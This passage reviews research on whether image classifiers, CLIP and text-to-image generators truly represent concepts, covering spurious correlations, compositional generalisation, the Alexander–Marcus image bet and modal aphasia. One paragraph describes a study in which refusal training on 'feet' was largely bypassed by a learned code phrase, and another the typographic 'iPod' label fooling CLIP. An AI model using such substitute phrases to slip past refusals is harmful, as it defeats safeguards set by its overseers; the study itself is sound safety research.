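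A second experiment left the whole network alone and changed only the test pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every background matched its bird. It got only 38.4% in its worst group on ordinary test pictures, but 94% when the same birds stood against plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey got 95.5%. So even the original last layer responded correctly to the birds when no background outweighed them. The researchers also found that the network's scores were close to a simple sum:

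$$s(\text{bird on background}) \approx s(\text{bird alone}) + s(\text{background alone})$$

The best predictor combined the cow and the sand in the same way, by adding their log-odds. An image of a bird can therefore be misclassified even when the bird's features favor the right label, if the background favors a wrong label more strongly.

These results count against the view that networks learn only associations. But both networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which has labels for many kinds of bird, so they could probably tell birds apart before training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a zero or a one in the top half as the accidental cue and a harder picture below. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on it completely and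 scored 0% in the worst group. A new readout could still recover the lower picture with high accuracy if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. When the digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of the images, the readout recovered all three kinds of picture nearly as well as a network trained on them alone.

Complete gradient starvation would produce the failure seen with cars and trucks. In the other cases, the model had learned the feature but gave it too little weight. A few exceptions in the training data seem to be enough for the model to learn the feature.

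In Firestone's example of the cat with an elephant's skin, the networks' answers alone couldn't show whether they already represented shape. Last-layer retraining also provides evidence on this question. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures with scrambled textures. On images whose shape and texture conflicted, the share of answers that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained entirely on such pictures reached 81.4%. The original network therefore contained some unused information about shape, but most of the improvement required changing the earlier layers. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* criticises the shape-versus-texture test for forcing a choice between conflicting cues, and reports that suppressing one cue at a time shows that these networks rely mainly on local shape.

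### Where retraining the last layer falls short

Retraining the last layer can separate the object from its context only if the embedding represents them separately. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) repeated this retraining on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch on the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%.

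Le and colleagues then examined what each neuron (a single number in the embedding) responded to. Some neurons responded to the patch and others to the lesion. A third group responded to the lesion in images without a patch, but to the patch in images that had one. The new last layer gave some neurons in this third group large weights, so the patch could still influence the answer. Kumar and colleagues describe this kind of entanglement, which supports the view that concepts are in pieces.

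The evidence has two weak points. It rests partly on activation maps for selected pictures, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that such maps may be inaccurate. They also had to paste patches onto malignant lesions to get a balanced set. After retraining, the network correctly classified 98.6% of the malignant lesions with a pasted patch, a much higher percentage than for those without one. The new last layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

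Several later works question whether the problem is in the last layer. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) calls it a "tenuous" assumption that networks learn both features and merely weight them badly at the end. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on lopsided and on clean data, layer by layer, and found that shortcut learning was spread through the whole network. The shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the accidental feature, and the deep layers mostly by losing the core feature, which a new last layer can't restore.

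It is also unclear why last-layer retraining works so well. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* reports that it improves worst-group accuracy even when the new images are about as imbalanced as the training set. The researchers' first explanation for this failed when they tested it. A rise in worst-group accuracy is therefore not a precise measure of how cleanly a network separates an object from its context.

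### Tracing the accidental cue

Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026) instead traced an accidental cue through a network in *Representation Is Not Reliance*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They started with a model that had learned a shortcut and used an automatic method to find visual patterns that might carry the cue. These patterns predicted the label in the biased data but stopped doing so when the data changed.

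The researchers then found the same patterns in a second model, trained without the bias. The patterns were still separable from one another and tied to coherent regions of the image. When the researchers restored the bias in the data, the patterns predicted the label again. So a network can represent an accidental cue without having learned to use it as a shortcut, and finding the carton watermark in an embedding would not prove that the classifier uses it. To test whether the biased model used the patterns, Gröbner and colleagues weakened them, and the model's reliance on them changed.

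They could trace the patterns through most layers. The patterns weakened only in the final stage, where the network pools its features over the whole image before classifying it. In a network that pools by averaging, the embedding is

$$z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the list of features at position $i$ and $N$ is the number of positions. The average keeps how much of each feature there is but loses where it was. Up to that point, the watermark and the carton are in different places, and afterwards the network can separate them only if they also activate different features.

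These findings support the view that the fault lies in how a network uses its representations. But they concern only the accidental cues, and a network that represents a watermark separately from its context may not represent a carton that way.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured how long a cue stays removable. They ran a classifier on a picture with the cue and on a matching picture without it. At one layer at a time, they replaced the numbers at the cue's location with those from the picture without the cue, and let the network finish. Their measure is the share of the cue's effect that this removes:

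$$W_l = \frac{s(\text{with cue}) - s(\text{cue replaced at layer } l)}{s(\text{with cue}) - s(\text{without cue})}$$

Here $s$ is the score of the label the network originally chose. If the score for "waterbird" is 6 with the water and 2 without it, and replacing the water's numbers at layer $l$ lowers the score to 3, then $W_l$ is 0.75.

On Waterbirds and a similar dataset of cars, replacement worked well in the early layers and usually stopped working about 60% of the way through the network. By then the cue's effect had spread to other positions. This is compatible with Gröbner and colleagues' findings, because a pattern can stay visible at its original position after its influence has moved elsewhere. The object and the background may also still be separable, since they could be represented along different directions at the same positions.

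Wang and Lu also measured how much the background still affected a network's predictions on Waterbirds after last-layer retraining. Their measure is the distance between the network's probabilities and those it gives without the background, on a scale where 0 means no effect. Retraining lowered this distance only from 0.89 to 0.61, although worst-group accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.8%. Their definition implies a value of 1 for an unchanged network, so the figures are better for comparing methods than as absolute amounts. Still, many answers had evidently become correct even though the background continued to affect them.

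In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues divided the activations behind a network's "basketball" score into orthogonal parts. In one example, the four parts corresponded to the court, the players' outfits, the faces and the ball. The researchers chose the number of parts and named them after looking at the results, so the division partly reflects their choices. Still, it suggests that a network can represent a ball separately from a court and count both as evidence of basketball.

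### Muting the cue

The success of retraining the last layer doesn't show that the old layer could have classified pictures from the bird alone, because the new layer learned from balanced pictures to give the bird more weight. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) kept the old layer and removed the cue from its input.

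They did this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts an embedding into a longer list of numbers and then rebuilds the embedding from that list. Because most of the numbers are zero for any given image, each number often comes to stand for one recognisable thing, such as a patch on the skin.

Ahsan and colleagues zeroed the 1% of numbers most strongly correlated with the accidental cue, then rebuilt the embedding and passed it to the unchanged classifier. The table compares this method's worst-group accuracy with that of last-layer retraining, using 25 or 200 labelled pictures from each group.

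| Network and dataset | Original | Retrained, 25 per group | Muted, 25 per group | Retrained, 200 per group | Muted, 200 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, skin lesions | 33.5% | 20.6% | 74.9% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| AlexNet, skin lesions | 38.6% | 47.0% | 52.8% | 66.1% | 58.9% |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 78.4% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 83.6% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 58.4% | 41.2% | 57.0% | 50.3% |

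The ResNet-50 results are some of the strongest support for the view that the network has the concept but something hides it. Its last layer had never been trained on balanced data, yet it classified far more of the difficult pictures correctly once the cue was muted, so it must already have given considerable weight to the lesion or the bird. AlexNet, an older network, still had a worst-group accuracy below 60% on both datasets after muting. Either its last layer gave the object too little weight, or the autoencoder could not separate the object from the cue in its embeddings.

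Accuracy stayed about the same until the researchers had muted more than 70% of the numbers. They take this as a sign of stable separation between the cue and the object, but it could also mean that many of the numbers rarely matter to the classifier.

### Neurons for a thing and its name

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) reports that some neurons in CLIP respond to the same subject in very different kinds of image. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a "Spider-Man" neuron, which responds to a photograph of a spider, a picture of the word "spider", and the comic-book hero in costume or in a drawing. The name recalls the "Halle Berry neuron" that neuroscientists had found in a human patient, which responded to pictures of the actress and to her written name.

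A CLIP neuron that responds to both photographs of spiders and images of the written word "spider" isn't merely detecting a texture or a shape, because the two kinds of image have almost no pixel patterns in common. People who think that models have concepts often cite these neurons for this reason. The evidence is less decisive than it looks, because CLIP's training pairs both kinds of image with captions that contain "spider". A system that learned only which images go with which words would also tend to treat them alike.

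*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports similar neurons in a language model that received images through an added encoder. Changing these neurons' activity could remove a concept from the model's description of a picture, so the model relied on them. Their response to matching images would not have been enough to show this.

The same neurons cause some of CLIP's strangest mistakes. CLIP recognises an apple correctly, but if somebody sticks a label with "iPod" on it, CLIP classifies the apple as an iPod. Even photographs of handwritten words often work, as OpenAI's announcement acknowledges. To see why, suppose that a neuron's activity is the sum of its response to the object and its response to the object's name:

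$$a = a_{\text{object}} + a_{\text{name}}$$

If a written name and a real object each contribute 3 to this neuron, it passes the same output to later layers in both cases. Other neurons may detect that the picture contains writing, but CLIP's training does little to make it discount the writing, because captions usually mention what a label says.

The apple is still in plain view, and CLIP names it correctly without the label. CLIP therefore has a concept of an apple, and the error partly fits the view that something hides that concept. But these neurons mix the word "iPod" with the object, which a person would keep separate, and this mixing is a form of entanglement. It seems to come from training with captions, since DINOv2, which was trained without them, did not pick up the planted words.

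Goh and colleagues also found neurons that tie regions or groups of people to stereotypes. One that responds to the Middle East also responds to terrorism, and one for immigration responds to Latin America. If later layers use such a neuron to recognise a region, they also receive the stereotype. The region may also have a separate direction spread across many neurons, so such a neuron doesn't prove that the whole embedding mixes the region with the stereotype. To find out, researchers would have to remove either the region or the stereotype and check what happens to the other.

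### Concepts that generators suppress or exaggerate

There is less evidence about generators, and much of it comes from finished pictures. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, took 10,000 captioned images from LAION and had four generators make a picture from each caption: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They passed the real and generated pictures through DINOv2 and then through a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 numbers, each treated as a concept. For concept $k$, they compared its average activity in the two sets:

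$$\delta_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\bar a_k^{\text{generated}} - \bar a_k^{\text{real}})}}$$

A value of 0.5 means the concept is equally active in both. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed below 0.1 and exaggerated above 0.9. Either label requires a difference in average activity of about 2.2.

The models suppressed concepts such as bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, and exaggerated wood textures, palm trees and dark shadows under animals. The two versions of Stable Diffusion had similar profiles, with a correlation of 0.82, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 was much less similar to PixArt (0.41) and Kandinsky (0.46). Some failures occurred in only one model. For example, Kandinsky left out a pan that the other three drew. Concepts that were rare in the real pictures tended to deviate more.

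Captions omit details, so a generator can't be expected to match every individual picture. Comparing averages is fairer, because a generator that reproduced its training distribution would add unmentioned feeders about as often as they appear in training images with similar captions. Guidance changes these frequencies by favouring typical images, which may partly explain why rare concepts are suppressed. The autoencoder also can't identify anything that DINOv2 doesn't detect.

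More importantly, it examines DINOv2's embeddings of the finished pictures rather than the generators' activations. It can therefore show that Stable Diffusion draws too few bird feeders, but not whether it represents a feeder separately from a garden. The result is consistent with all three views. Critics would expect generators to omit rare things, a hidden concept might not appear in the picture, and Kumar and colleagues expect disordered representations wherever data is scarce. Interventions on the prompt or its embedding give better clues about whether generators represent objects separately from their context. For example, one intervention partly recovered a purple Earth from an early state of the text encoder.

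### Removing one feature without disturbing others

If an encoder represents each feature separately, it should be possible to remove one and leave the rest unchanged. Zaigrajew and colleagues built their benchmark, which includes the planted words, to test this. For CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, they compared the embeddings of up to 500 pictures with a feature and as many without it to find a direction for that feature. They then removed the part of an embedding that lay along that direction.

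They introduced two measures of the side effects of removing a feature. Cross-concept robustness is how well one feature can still be detected after another is removed. Collateral damage is the change in a classifier's accuracy on pictures that never had the removed feature. For example, removing "patch" should not affect accuracy on photographs of lesions without a patch.

Some linear probes separated the features as well as more flexible ones did, which suggests that these encoders often store a feature along a single direction and fits the view that they represent the concepts. A linear support vector machine, which finds the widest gap between pictures with and without a feature, was best at separating the features and keeping their directions apart. Removing a feature with it still damaged some other information, often more than methods based on sparse autoencoders did. Even in simpler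 tests with artificially added features, only some methods removed the feature perfectly.

The remaining damage fits the view that concepts are in pieces, but the removal method could also be responsible. It sets the component along the feature's direction to zero, whereas an ordinary picture without the feature may have a component of, say, 0.4 there. If a linear classifier's weights have a component of 0.5 along the same direction, removal changes its score by

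$$0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$$

even though the picture contained nothing to remove. That can tip a close decision. Some of the damage may therefore disappear with a method that restores the usual value for pictures without the feature instead of zero.

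## Do concepts survive new combinations and new tasks?

A model that represents cows separately from grass should be able to place a cow in a setting where the training pictures never showed one, but a model that has only learned that cows go with pastures should fail when the pasture is gone. Researchers call the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways compositionality. It greatly reduces how much a model has to learn. If pictures vary in four properties, with 6, 5, 4 and 7 possible values, there are only 22 values to learn but 6 × 5 × 4 × 7 = 840 combinations.

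The test works only if the combination is new. Nobody can be sure of that for a model trained on billions of web images, which may well include a cow on a beach. Some researchers have therefore trained small generators on artificial pictures, leaving certain combinations out.

### Missing shapes and colours

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on pictures of a single object that was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The training set included four of the eight possible combinations: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. The models received three numbers, one for each property, instead of a written prompt, so a text encoder could not have caused any failure.

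The model learned to draw the missing combinations, starting with those closest to the training pictures. After four passes through the data, it got rough shapes and sizes right but drew nearly everything in red, the colour of most training pictures. After around 20 passes, it could draw blue objects that differed from a training picture in one property. The small blue triangle differs from every training picture in at least two properties, and the model learned to draw it only after around 40 passes, quite suddenly.

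The suddenness is less mysterious than it looks. Okawa and colleagues scored each picture by multiplying three probabilities:

$$\text{accuracy} = P(\text{shape right}) \times P(\text{colour right}) \times P(\text{size right})$$

If shape and size are each at 0.95 and colour is at 0.1, the score is 0.09. When colour reaches 0.95, the score rises to 0.86, although only one of the three abilities has changed. The same multiplication applies to any prompt with several requirements.

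With a different set of four training combinations, the model never learned to recombine properly. The training pictures showed large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small blue triangles. Everything small was a triangle, which created a spurious correlation between size and shape. When asked for a small circle, the model drew a small triangle. Further training on large blue triangles didn't correct the error, and further training on small circles made the model forget much of what it had learned.

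So the same kind of network can learn size as a property of any shape or only of triangles, depending on its training examples. This may be why Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw lizards and goldfish in unusual colours but, when asked for a coloured panda, changed the background or the lighting instead. Okawa and colleagues suggest that it had probably never seen pandas in other colours.

### Abilities that the prompt doesn't reach

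In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at the period before a model succeeds. They trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, and tested them on small blue ones. Early in training, the models instead drew one of the kinds of circle they had seen. In some of the five runs, they drew small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps, but in others they never did.

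Park and colleagues then tried to elicit the combination by exaggerating the colour in the prompt, for example by raising blue from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowering red and green. They also tried adding the component for "blue" directly to the model's internal activations. Both methods worked in every run from about step 6,000, and neither worked before then, so the researchers were not simply forcing blue onto the picture. The models had learned to combine small with blue, but the ordinary prompt failed to produce the combination for at least another 2,000 steps.

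These were tiny pictures with two properties, but something similar happened with CelebA's portraits. After two million training steps, a model that had never seen women with hats still drew women bareheaded when asked for a hat. The researchers could get it to add the hat by changing its activations. This is some of the best evidence for the view that generators have concepts that something else keeps from appearing in their images.

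Captions rarely say that a strawberry is red, because the picture shows it. To imitate this kind of omission, Park and colleagues also deleted the word "red" from a share of the training prompts for red triangles, then asked the model for a blue triangle, which it had never seen. With no deletions, the model drew one correctly. As the share of deletions rose, the triangle came out purple and then red. When they deleted every "red", the model drew only red triangles, whatever the prompt.

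At a share of one half, the model could draw blue triangles before the ordinary prompt reliably produced them. An exaggerated prompt produced them every time after about 1,000 steps, while the ordinary prompt still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. Captions that leave out obvious colours can therefore weaken the connection between the prompt and a colour the model is able to apply or, in the extreme, tie the colour to the object so firmly that the model doesn't represent the two separately. Either problem could explain why a commercial generator draws a red strawberry for "yellow strawberry", or a blue Earth for "purple planet".

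### What DALL-E 2 could not draw

The argument about larger models began in earnest in 2022 with DALL-E 2, which produced strikingly inventive images but could not reliably draw "a red cube on top of a blue cube". *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (2022), which Gary Marcus co-wrote, reports that when a prompt named two or three objects, the system almost always drew all of them, and that it usually drew a requested property somewhere in the picture, though not necessarily on the right object.

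In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) tested prompts describing 15 basic relations, such as one thing lying on another or one figure helping another. The 169 people who judged the pictures found that only about 22% matched the prompt. Conwell and Ullman concluded that image generators "do not yet have a grasp of even basic relations".

A system that responds to the words in a prompt but ignores their order would make these mistakes. CLIP, on which DALL-E 2 was partly built, may be part of the cause. The wrong captions in CLIP's training batches rarely contain the same words as the right one in a different order, so CLIP can do well in training without distinguishing a red cube on a blue one from a blue cube on a red one. If CLIP did contribute to the mistakes, DALL-E 2's pictures were poor evidence of what the rest of the system could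 draw.

DALL-E 3 did much better on the same prompts. Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, made sure that no language model rewrote the prompts first. For "in", "on" and "near", more than 80% of people on average accepted a picture as a match, compared with under 40% for DALL-E 2. But when the researchers swapped the two objects, so that a rabbit chased a tiger, the scores fell, most of all for "chasing", "on" and "in", and hardly at all for "near" and "touching", where the swap doesn't change the meaning. DALL-E 3 also did badly on most prompts that combined two relations.

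Fu and colleagues attribute the drop to the rarity of such scenes in the training data. Their check supports this only weakly, since the correlation between a prompt's probability under a language model and how well the pictures matched the prompt was 0.09.

### Scott Alexander's bet

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected such errors to disappear within months, perhaps with a slightly better language model. A commenter called Vitor replied that they came from the lack of an internal model of the world. In June 2022 the two of them bet $100 on how the best image generator of 1 June 2025 would handle five prompts:

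- a library scene in stained glass, where a woman carries a raven on her shoulder and the bird holds a key in its beak
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who looks at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space with a lipstick-wearing fox in their arms
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

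The generator would get ten attempts at each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three of the prompts produced a picture that was right in every detail.

In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander declared victory based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen would not draw people, so the pictures showed robots instead. Many readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that supplies human raters for AI systems, had ten of them judge each picture. They agreed only about the cat. They split evenly on one llama picture because what Alexander took for a bell looked more like a globe. Nobody thought the robot in the last picture looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim, and the bet continued.

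| Date | Generator | Who judged | Prompts met |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander and Gwern | 5 of 5 |

Judges continued to disagree about details. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, a LessWrong forum post, gave Imagen 3 four out of five. The last result was clearer. According to Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, GPT-4o got all five right on the first try, and Gwern, the writer both sides had accepted as referee, agreed that Alexander had won.

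The rules were generous to Alexander, as the other bettor, apparently Vitor, acknowledged in a comment on Marcus's newsletter. If a generator gets a scene right with probability $p$, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^{10}$$

At $p = 0.1$ this is 65%, which gives a 77% chance of passing three prompts out of five, so a generator that was wrong nine times out of ten could have won the bet. But it would almost never get five different scenes right at the first attempt. Even at $p = 0.5$ the chance of that is 3%, so GPT-4o's result is much stronger evidence than the bet required.

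### Had GPT-4o mastered composition?

Alexander took the result as support for a broader claim, that "real understanding" is just matching sufficiently deep patterns. He also reported that GPT-4o could not quite draw a fox with lipstick, a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. He compared this to a person hearing a long instruction once and having to keep it all in mind.

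In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but rejected the broader claim. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, or a company could have prepared for them. Marcus wrote a new prompt with five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and GPT-4o failed it four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

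Bohacek and colleagues found cases in which older generators reproduced very specific visual templates from their training data. But memorisation probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's success, because Marcus himself reports that it correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a red basketball rests on a blue frisbee that a scientist is holding. That scene is of the same kind as those in the bet but, unlike them, had not been circulating for three years.

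Long prompts are also harder for a simple reason. If a generator draws each of five characters correctly 80% of the time, it gets the whole stage right in

$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%$$

of its attempts, and four failures in a row are then unremarkable, with a probability of about 20%. The kind of error is more informative. GPT-4o gave the one-armed man two arms and the three-headed bear two heads. The prompts in the bet put whole objects into new arrangements, while most of Marcus's characters require a change to the parts of a familiar body. A model could represent "bear" as something it can place anywhere without representing "head" as something it can add to a bear.

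### The same kinds of prompt in 2026

In 2022 Marcus used "horse rides astronaut" as his standard example of a scene that generators could not draw. In April 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 that includes this scene. A horse rides an astronaut, the astronaut rides a pelican, and the pelican rides a bicycle while a police car chases it. The model also added a road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS" that was not in the prompt, and the astronaut's toes looked odd.

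Scores on standard tests have risen as well. GenEval, a set of short prompts about objects, numbers, colours and positions, had a top score of 0.61 when it appeared in 2023, and recent models reach about 0.90. Position used to be a particular weakness. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports position scores of 0.22 for FLUX.1, 0.34 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 0.85 for the generator it introduces. GPT Image 1 scored 0.92 for drawing two requested objects but 0.61 for giving each object its own attributes. On a larger test in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026), Nano Banana similarly scored higher for prompts with many objects (85.7 out of 100) than for prompts with many relations (72.6).

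Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) wrote the 801 prompts in *GenOlympiad* to find what the best models still cannot do. The prompts have hard, checkable requirements, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, a compass needle that points at the setting sun, or a football team that celebrates because it came last. The table shows strict scores, the percentage of pictures that met every requirement.

| System | All prompts | Against common sense | Requires a calculation | Space and perspective |
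|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 27.8 | 38.1 | 11.2 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 23.0 | 6.5 | 18.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 33.0 | 55.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing by writing code | 40.5 | 38.4 | 58.4 | 26.7 |

Hu and colleagues chose the prompts for their difficulty, so these scores don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. The second and third rows are the most useful to compare because they use the same image model. Once a language model had worked out which numbers the dice should show, GPT-Image-2.5 could usually draw them. Many of its failures therefore came from working out what to draw, and a better prompt can fix those. Rewriting the prompts didn't improve the scores for space and perspective. For prompts that go against common sense, it raised the score by ten points, but two thirds of the pictures were still wrong.

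### Drawing a poster and describing it

In all these tests, the model has to produce a picture. A person who can draw a triangle can normally also say that it has three corners. *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ChatGPT-5 could describe pictures it could draw from memory.

Researchers chose nine famous, detailed film posters. For each one, they asked ChatGPT-5 for an image and, in a separate conversation, for a written description. Claude Opus 4.1 drew up a list of requirements for each poster, which the researchers checked by hand, and graded the image and the description against it. The descriptions failed 45% of the requirements and the images about 6%. For example, ChatGPT-5 reproduced the poster for the second Harry Potter film almost perfectly, but its written description gave Harry a wand instead of a sword and added Dumbledore, Snape and Draco Malfoy,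 who aren't on the poster.

The method exaggerates the gap somewhat. Whenever a model invented something, the researchers added a requirement that the thing be absent, such as "Snape is not present". Almost all the inventions were in the descriptions, so the descriptions were almost certain to fail these added requirements. In the one round of grading for which Aerni and colleagues give full counts, the descriptions failed 63 of 143 requirements (44%). Without the added requirements, they failed 43 of 122 (35%), which is still far more than the 6 of 122 (5%) that the images failed. But the researchers had picked posters that the model had memorised well, and they graded the best image when it returned several, so these nine posters can't show how large the gap typically is.

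Another possible explanation is simply that a separate image model stores the posters. OpenAI hasn't published how ChatGPT-5 makes images, but Aerni and colleagues think a separate model is unlikely to fully explain the result. They repeated the test on two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, in which a single language model handles both text and images. They trained only that language model and froze everything else, so whatever the system learned had to be stored there.

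In one experiment, the models learned to draw 600 invented people from their names. They got most of the hairstyles, hair colours, eye colours and accessories right. When asked multiple-choice questions about the same people, they were about a third as accurate, barely better than guessing.

A second experiment also tested new combinations. Each picture showed a shape in one corner of a patterned background, and the researchers gave every shape, position, colour and pattern its own made-up word, such as "leamasifer" for a triangle. The 22 words could be combined to describe 840 pictures. The models trained on 672 of these and then drew the other 168 with high accuracy, so they had learned what each word contributes to a picture rather than just memorising whole prompts.

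When asked what the words meant, the same models often did little better than chance. Janus-Pro put the shape in the correct corner in about 97% of its pictures, but chose the correct corner less than 25% of the time when given four options. It answered questions about shapes correctly about 23% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

This result is less surprising given that the training rewarded only producing pictures from words, and no example connected "leamasifer" with the word "triangle". Aerni and colleagues compare it to the "reversal curse", the finding that language models trained on "A is B" often can't complete "B is A". The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because someone who had learned to draw a leamasifer could draw one and look at it before answering, whereas these models had to answer without a picture. Telling ChatGPT-5 to visualise a poster before describing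 it didn't close the gap, but the model couldn't produce an actual image as part of its reasoning.

If a concept learned for drawing is hard to reach through text, a safeguard that works on text may miss it. To test this, Aerni and colleagues used pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. They taught Janus-Pro to draw feet for the phrase "secondary balance units", then trained it to refuse requests that mention feet. It refused 89% of those, but an average of only 24% of requests with the unusual phrase. All of the refusals for the unusual phrase came from one of three training runs. Any filter that relies on particular words has this weakness to some extent, so modal aphasia alone doesn't explain the result.

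### Five-legged animals

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have the opposite problem, in that what they have learned about an object can override what the picture shows. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed five models pictures of birds with three legs and mammals with five, and asked them to count the legs. The average accuracy was 2.12%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got none of the altered animals right. It was correct for 5.8% of altered shoe logos, such as one with an extra stripe, and for about 10% of flags with the wrong number of stars or stripes. These scores are from spring 2025 and are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

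Vo and colleagues conclude that the models mostly answered from memory. The same arithmetic as in the cow-on-sand example shows how this can happen. Suppose training has made four legs 10,000 times as probable as five for a dog, and the picture, as the model encodes it, favours five by 1,000 to 1. The odds are still 10 to 1 for four, so the model answers "four" with 91% confidence. Poor visual perception also contributes, because the weaker the evidence from the picture, the more the answer depends on the usual number. The models did slightly worse on birds, whose legs are thinner.

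Finding the cause of the miscounts would require a control in which the model counts equally thin parts on an unfamiliar object. If it counts those correctly, it can detect and count such parts, and what it learned about the animal causes the error. If it fails there too, it hardly detected the extra leg. In both cases, the models didn't treat "leg" as something to count regardless of how many the animal usually has.

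### Generators that classify

A text-to-image model can also name what is in a photograph, though nobody trained it for that. A program adds noise to the photograph and has the model predict the noise several times, each time with a different label as the prompt. The label with the most accurate prediction wins:

$$\hat y = \arg\min_y\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_y)\big\|^2$$

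Here $c_y$ is a prompt such as "a photo of a cat". The model is trained to minimise this same error, and a low error means, roughly, that the photograph is probable given the label.

In a 2023 paper, *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos tested Google's Imagen and other generators as classifiers on pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as the cat with an elephant's skin. Among Imagen's answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 99% matched the shape. For the ImageNet classifier that Kirichenko and colleagues tested, the figure was 21%.

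So Imagen could recognise cats using what it had learned in order to draw them. This need not contradict modal aphasia, because the same denoiser performs both tasks here, whereas Janus-Pro failed when it had to answer in words. Imagen also differs from an ordinary classifier in size and training data, and the noise may also help, since it wipes out fine texture before it hides the outline.

In 2025, Li, Kumar and Pathak trained generative classifiers on datasets with spurious correlations, where ordinary classifiers learn shortcuts. Their paper, *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, reports better results than earlier methods on five standard tests. This may be because a denoiser is less prone to gradient starvation. Even when the background reveals a bird's label, the denoiser's loss stays high until it can also predict the bird itself. But even a perfect generative model will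 classify a half-hidden cow on sand as a camel if the sand is stronger evidence than the visible part of the cow.

### Oaths and promises

Unlike cows and triangles, abstract concepts such as loyalty have no shape. In *ACVA-Bench*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) gave six generators only a single Chinese word for such a concept and asked for a picture without text. They collected 2,700 pictures for 150 words. Another model then checked each picture against questions based on dictionary definitions, such as whether a picture of loyalty shows lasting support and not just two people standing together.

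GPT-Image-2 passed on 90% of its pictures, compared with 13% for Qwen-Image. The generators did best on physical and quantitative concepts, such as colour and distance. They did worst on communication, such as excuses and criticism, where the meaning depends on what someone says and intends. These scores are only a rough guide, because their correlation with human ratings of 90 pictures was 0.36.

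Wang and colleagues also chose 30 pairs of closely related words and used a judge model to classify generated pictures as one of the two words in a pair. The model was right 81.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was always right for "marriage" and "family", because the generators drew weddings for one and households for the other. For "oath" and "promise", the generators drew raised hands, handshakes and contracts for both words, and the model was right only 47% of the time.

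A generator that had not learned the difference between two words would produce this result, but a good illustrator might too. A single picture can't easily show that an oath is a solemn public commitment while a promise need not be. Drawings by people would provide the missing comparison.

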